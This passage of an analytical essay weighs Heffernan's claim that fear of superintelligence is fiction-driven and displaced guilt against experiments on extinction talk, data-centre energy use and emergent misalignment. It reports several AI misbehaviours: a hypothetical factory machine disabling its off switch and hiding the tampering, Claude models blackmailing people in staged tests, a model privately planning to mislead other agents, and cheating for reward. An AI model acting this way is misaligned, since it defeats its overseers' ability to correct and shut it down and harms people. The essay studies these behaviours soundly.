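James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, attacked the TESCREAL label from the left in their 2023 reply, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". According to Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), they returned to the subject in an interview that also covered the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and possible alternatives to it. Hughes has long argued for a democratic, egalitarian transhumanism, which is some evidence against treating the TESCREAL ideologies as a single political movement.

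Heffernan cites the same article, but only for a passage on robots and "uplifted" animals (those with artificially raised intelligence). She says Hughes writes about such creatures as if they were about to exist. Her description is fair to one sentence she quotes, in which these beings "will almost certainly" complicate our politics. The next sentence only raises the possibility, with a "what if", that humanity's eclipse by such descendants would be the best future for sentient life. She doesn't discuss the two men's defence against Gebru and Torres, or use the TESCREAL label.

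Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It does give some information about who knew whom and who paid for what. Häggström concedes that some of Torres's sociology fits, since the heads of three leading laboratories endorsed the warning about extinction and kept racing to develop AI. But he accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton misleadingly. They quoted his statement that the threat from superior machines was more serious than bias and discrimination, but left out his addition that these were "happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

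### Does talk of extinction divert attention?

Whether talk of extinction hides present harms depends largely on whether attention to AI is fixed. Bareis and colleagues assume that it is, and write that resources spent on one possible future "inevitably" come from another future or from a present problem. Häggström points out that a scare about extinction might instead make people think harder about AI in general, and so increase concern about bias too. Evidence is needed to determine which effect is larger.

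The best experiments so far support Häggström, within their limits. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

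The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants in every group of the third study thought more likely than extinction. In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the larger third study.

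Some readers have made too much of these experiments, which don't settle whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But a rating scale lets people be very worried about everything at once, while a newspaper has only one front page, a parliament has limited hours, and a foundation has to turn applicants down. The experiments also measured what people thought after reading five headlines, not after years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions.

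Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, looked for signs that the warnings of spring 2023 had drawn attention away from current harms. Google searches for most of the critics and their organisations held steady or rose. In Grunewald's statistical model, greater interest in existential risk was associated with less interest in copyright but more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and leans towards the existential-risk side, calls each piece of evidence weak. The evidence also stops in 2023, and the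 grants might have been larger without the warnings.

The policy record is mixed. O'Sullivan complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put its strongest requirements on developers of very large models. Grunewald replies, in effect, that the order also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and that the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics, because three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. However, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports that the House of Lords soon warned against this kind of distraction.

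Warning about extinction may not even be a very good way to get people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. They work for advocacy groups that want a public campaign on AI, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work.

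### Electricity and the ballot box

Heffernan calls the AI industry resource-intensive but gives no figures. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). That is less than 2 per cent of the nearly 30,000 terawatt-hours the world uses each year, and it includes data centres that handle email, films and banking. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' use would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, or about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. AI facilities account for roughly three quarters of the growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026).

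Heffernan is right that AI's environmental burden is real and growing quickly, but AI is still a small part of the climate problem. The figures also don't show that talk of extinction caused any of that burden. She wishes investors had backed heat pumps, public transport and tree planting instead, but most investors presumably chose AI because they hoped to make money.

Data centres burden some places much more than others, and people there have objected. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents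 cite utility bills, water use and air pollution.

After more than three years of prominent warnings about extinction, voters could still see a present harm and act on it, which counts against the strongest form of the distraction claim. It is weaker evidence about harms to people who are far away or out of sight. Voters who dread a higher electricity bill already know about that harm, but they may never hear of the people overseas who label violent images for an AI company. If talk of extinction draws attention away from any present harms, they are more likely to be harms like those workers face.

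### Fear as displaced guilt

Heffernan's main example of displacement is Hinton, who told CNN that a much more intelligent machine would be very good at manipulation, and that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. Heffernan thinks he is projecting human violence toward other animals onto machines. In her view, people in the industry imagine themselves as the next victims of that violence instead of admitting the harm it has done.

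The idea that fear of machines takes the place of knowledge about present harms is hard to test. If it were true, we would expect people who feel that fear to avoid the subject of those harms, but many don't. Hinton called for urgent action on discrimination in the same remark about the greater threat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms AI already does could make other existential risks worse, which gives anyone afraid of extinction a reason to work on those harms. Häggström ends his essay by asking the two camps to unite.

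A psychoanalytic critic could answer that people often admit something in words but act as if they didn't know it. That would describe the heads of AI companies who warn of disaster while building larger data centres. A simpler explanation would be that they want to win and think their rivals would be more careless. To support displacement, Heffernan would need evidence that ambition can't explain, such as a comparison showing that researchers who fear rogue machines do less about pollution or low pay than colleagues in the same jobs who don't share that fear. She offers no such comparison.

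Heffernan's appeal to guilt also doesn't explain why Turing said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control, since there were only a few computers in the world then and no AI industry. It probably doesn't explain why participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments became more worried after reading a few headlines, since few of them can have had reason to feel guilty about an AI company.

Häggström also guesses at the critics' psychology. He suggests that some of them see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so can't make sense of a danger that would kill everyone alike. He labels this speculation, and he offers it only after arguing at length that the danger is real. Heffernan likewise needs to show that the reasons for fearing this danger are bad before she can call the fear a displacement, because people who have good reasons to fear something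 need no unconscious motive to fear it.

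## The case that the risk does not depend on fiction

In the abstract of *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan calls the fear of superintelligence an "irrational anxiety, given that fiction is not science". Taken alone, this argument is a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of the reasons for it.

The history of the atomic bomb shows that a fear can come partly from fiction and still concern a real danger. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the next year he realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. He later said he kept his patent secret because he knew from Wells what it would mean. A critic in 1934 could have correctly traced much of Szilard's fear to a novel, but that would not have shown whether a chain reaction would work. Physicists found out in 1939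 by measuring the neutrons that uranium gives off when it splits.

A belief's origin matters when nothing else supports it. If ten people expect a flood, and all ten heard about it from a man who made it up, their agreement is not evidence that one is coming. Heffernan thinks the fear of superintelligence has the same problem, because she says the industry uses fiction "in lieu of scientific evidence". If she is right about the evidence, her argument isn't a fallacy. The dispute therefore depends on whether there are reasons, independent of fiction, to expect dangerous machines.

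Two of the best-known believers in the danger have warned against reasoning from stories. In his 2002 essay on existential risks, Bostrom argued that people get much of their picture of the future from films and novels, so they probably overestimate the likelihood of futures that would be fun to watch. He called this "good-story bias". Sudden human extinction, with no warning and no heroes, would make a dull film, but it may be more likely than a war in which people beat an army of robots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, made a similar complaint in "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007). He argued that a story isn't a sample of anything that happened, because its author invented it, and that people therefore shouldn't use *The Terminator* as the starting point for a discussion of AI, even if they adjust from there.

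Heffernan discusses neither warning. The warnings show that people in the movement knew a story is not a reason to believe something, though they don't prove that the two men took their own advice. The bias Bostrom described would also inflate fears of a robot uprising.

### Goals and an off switch

Bostrom gave two main reasons in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. That skill doesn't determine which ends are worth having, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. The second, instrumental convergence, is that some means, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and gaining resources, are useful for a great many ends.

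Suppose a machine runs a factory, and its only goal is to make as many bolts as possible over the next 100 days. It makes 1,000 a day. There is a 20 per cent chance that the owners will switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected output is 0.8 × 100,000, or 80,000 bolts. If it can safely disable the switch, its expected output rises to 100,000. Taking over a second factory would double either number. Nobody gave this machine a wish to live or a love of power, and the calculation would be the same if it made vaccines instead of bolts.

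The example also shows how the argument can fail. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the owners catch the machine tampering and shut it down at once. Tampering then gives an expected 70,000 bolts, so the machine does better to leave the switch alone. It would also leave the switch alone if its goal included obeying the owners, or if it planned no further than the next order. But a more capable machine might be better at hiding the tampering, and once the chance of getting caught fell below 20 per cent, tampering would give more expected bolts than leaving the switch alone. This is why Bostrom worries more about very capable machines than about ordinary ones. We can't infer from his two claims how likely engineers are to build a machine with such a goal.

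Heffernan comes nearest to this argument when she writes that we should fear the spread of the industry's limited kind of intelligence, not rogue machines. Bostrom could accept her description of that intelligence, because the machine he has in mind is very good at strategy and has no sense of what is worth doing. Her objection would count against him only if a machine could not do harm without the missing parts of human intelligence.

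### Kurzweil's extrapolation

Kurzweil bases his argument on measurements. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 had bought since about 1900. The number grew exponentially as engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He estimated that 10^16 calculations per second would match a human brain, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020.

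Ray Kurzweil projected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all human brains together. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add a billion times that capacity annually. He chose 2045 for the singularity on this basis.

Heffernan's 2023 paper mentions Kurzweil only as a co-founder of Singularity University. His numbers can be checked, and some were too optimistic. A graphics card that cost about $700 in 2020 could do roughly 3 × 10^13 calculations per second, so by that measure $1,000 bought a couple of hundred times less computing speed than he had forecast. His estimate for the brain is also very uncertain. A larger problem is that a fast computer isn't intelligent without the right program. Heffernan made a similar point when she told her university that people in the field confuse intelligence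 with storage, data and speed. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's graph, but it doesn't explain why machines with more of all three have become so much more capable since she wrote her paper.

### What AI could do by the end of 2026

In that paper, Heffernan remarks in brackets that artificial general intelligence "does not exist". She is probably still right in December 2026 if the term means a machine that equals people in every field, but her remark is less reassuring than it was.

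On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

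One proof doesn't amount to superintelligence, but it is evidence that predictions of very capable machines are based on more than stories. Heffernan's title may be true, since nobody has shown that Claude is alive or feels anything. But a machine doesn't need to be alive to help prove a theorem, as Claude did, or to be dangerous, as Bostrom's factory machine would be.

### Emergent misalignment

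A capable machine is dangerous in Bostrom's sense only if its makers can't control what it does. Some surprising evidence about whether they can comes from experiments on large language models. Companies train these models on huge amounts of text and then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that were answered with insecure code (described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). When they then asked the model about other subjects, its answers included malicious advice and the claim that AI should enslave humans. The rate of such answers on unrelated tasks rose from 0 to about 20 per cent, according to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026). The effect disappeared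 when the people in the training examples said they wanted the insecure code for a computer security class, so the bad code alone didn't cause it. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant quietly harms its user.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, and its first suggestion was to rob a bank. In their tests, training the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the effect.

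Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn fine-tuned four smaller models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to general questions were then misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways that developers don't want. When the same models were fine-tuned on good advice, less than half a per cent of their answers were misaligned.

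These experiments show that developers can make one narrow change to a model and get a broad change they didn't intend. They are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because most of the bad behaviour was talk, and a machine with a secret plan would be unlikely to announce that it wanted to enslave people. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from several companies have also sometimes acted against their developers' intentions in staged tests.

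### Models that learn from stories

Heffernan could reasonably reply that a model that threatens people may simply be repeating a plot it learned from. Language models learn from text, and people have written a great deal about machines that turn on their makers.

Research on emergent misalignment partly supports this. Wang and colleagues broke a model's internal activity into patterns, or "features", that people can try to interpret, and identified the ten that most influenced the bad behaviour. The most influential was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and several others were linked to fiction, including fan fiction. When the researchers strengthened the top feature, GPT-4o answered in the style of a cartoon villain.

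Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features in their own models. They found stories of villains and domination, some from fan sites, and a lot of sarcastic political blogging. Training models on those human-written pages did not reliably make them misbehave. When models were instead trained on questions and answers that another AI had written from the same pages, up to 10 per cent of their answers were misaligned, compared with about 4 per cent when the same model was trained on pairs based on random pages. One explanation they offer is that a model learns the villain character during its original training, and fine-tuning then attaches that character to the assistant.

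Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including stories about characters such as HAL 9000. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the training text, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action.

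| Training text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is impressive. The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because random guessing between two options would pick the misaligned one half the time, and the increase did not carry over to the second set of questions. After Tice and colleagues trained the models further as assistants, the one trained on extra accounts of bad AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, though adding such accounts late in training did have a lasting bad effect. The experiment also can't separate the effect of fiction from that of other writing about AI, because the filter removed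 factual discussion of AI too, and the added documents included imitation research papers and news articles as well as science fiction.

Anthropic has blamed stories more directly. When earlier Claude models tried to blackmail people in tests, the company concluded that "the original source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). Kutasov and colleagues add that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so it didn't cover situations where the model acted on its own. They think the model fell back on expectations about AI that it had "most likely" learned from science fiction. In one of their tests, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

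They then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. This shows that good stories can help, but it doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, without any stories about AI, reduced misbehaviour in the tests almost to zero.

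### How far the reply goes

Two other results suggest that rogue-machine stories are only part of the explanation. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained models on documents that described chatbots' human users as exploitative, and those models also behaved worse. The researchers then put one of them in a simulation with four other AI agents that shared a limited resource. In all 15 runs, the group used up the resource after the trained model had privately planned to mislead the others. Training on text about misaligned AI did not produce the same pattern.

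The second result concerns models that learn to cheat because cheating earns a high score in training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found this could lead to wider misbehaviour, which went away when they trained the model on documents that broke the link between cheating and being bad. So what the model had read affected how far the misbehaviour spread, but the cheating itself began with the scoring.

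Later training can also override what a model has read. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach a model to follow a charter of trading rules instead of chasing profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice, and it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time when the two conflicted. When they changed 164 of the examples to favour profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent, although the model endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before. This suggests that later training could weaken the influence of good stories as well as bad ones.

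The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that stories about misaligned AI make models misaligned only when the stories are very prominent in training and developers do little afterwards to correct the effect. The group has an interest in the answer because it wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about dangerous AI.

Even so, the experiments support and extend Heffernan's account of a circle between fiction and research. She described scientists who read stories and film-makers who consulted scientists. Language models now learn from the stories too, and one that copies a fictional villain somewhat resembles David, who takes *Pinocchio* as fact. Tice and colleagues used texts such as *AI 2027* to generate their test questions and, citing Bostrom, designed the bad options to be useful for many goals.

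Companies are now commissioning fiction to fix the problem. Anthropic's experiments included about 12,000 computer-written stories, many of them about AIs with good "mental health", and Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a proposal to flood the internet with stories about kind machines. Heffernan objected when SciFutures hired writers to promote its clients' "preferred" futures, and she would probably criticize these efforts too.

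But the reply doesn't make the behaviour harmless. Claiming that it does would repeat the genetic fallacy, this time about actions instead of beliefs. A man who copies a bank robbery from a film has still robbed a bank, and a blackmail email does the same damage whether the program that sent it was pursuing a goal or imitating a thriller.

The right response depends on why models misbehave. If the main cause is the text they are trained on, better text and better training may be enough. But if Bostrom is right, a sufficiently capable machine with the wrong goal could work out the advantage of disabling its off switch even if it had never encountered the idea in a story. The experiments so far don't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that picks the self-serving option may be copying a character or doing what serves its goal.

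### A position between the two

Some researchers accept that AI is powerful without expecting a superintelligence to overpower everything else. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised both utopian and dystopian accounts for treating AI as something like a separate species. Heffernan could agree. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on the technology. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless people find safe ways to shorten them.

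They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, the loop Good described in the 1960s, and want to measure progress towards it. So far they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this pattern, since a computer can check every line. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

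The position of Kapoor and colleagues is easier to defend for AI's benefits than for its dangers. A hospital can take years to adopt a new treatment, but a blackmailer doesn't need anyone's approval. Besides slow institutions, Kapoor and colleagues count making AI systems behave well as one of several defences, and they want much more work on resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence.
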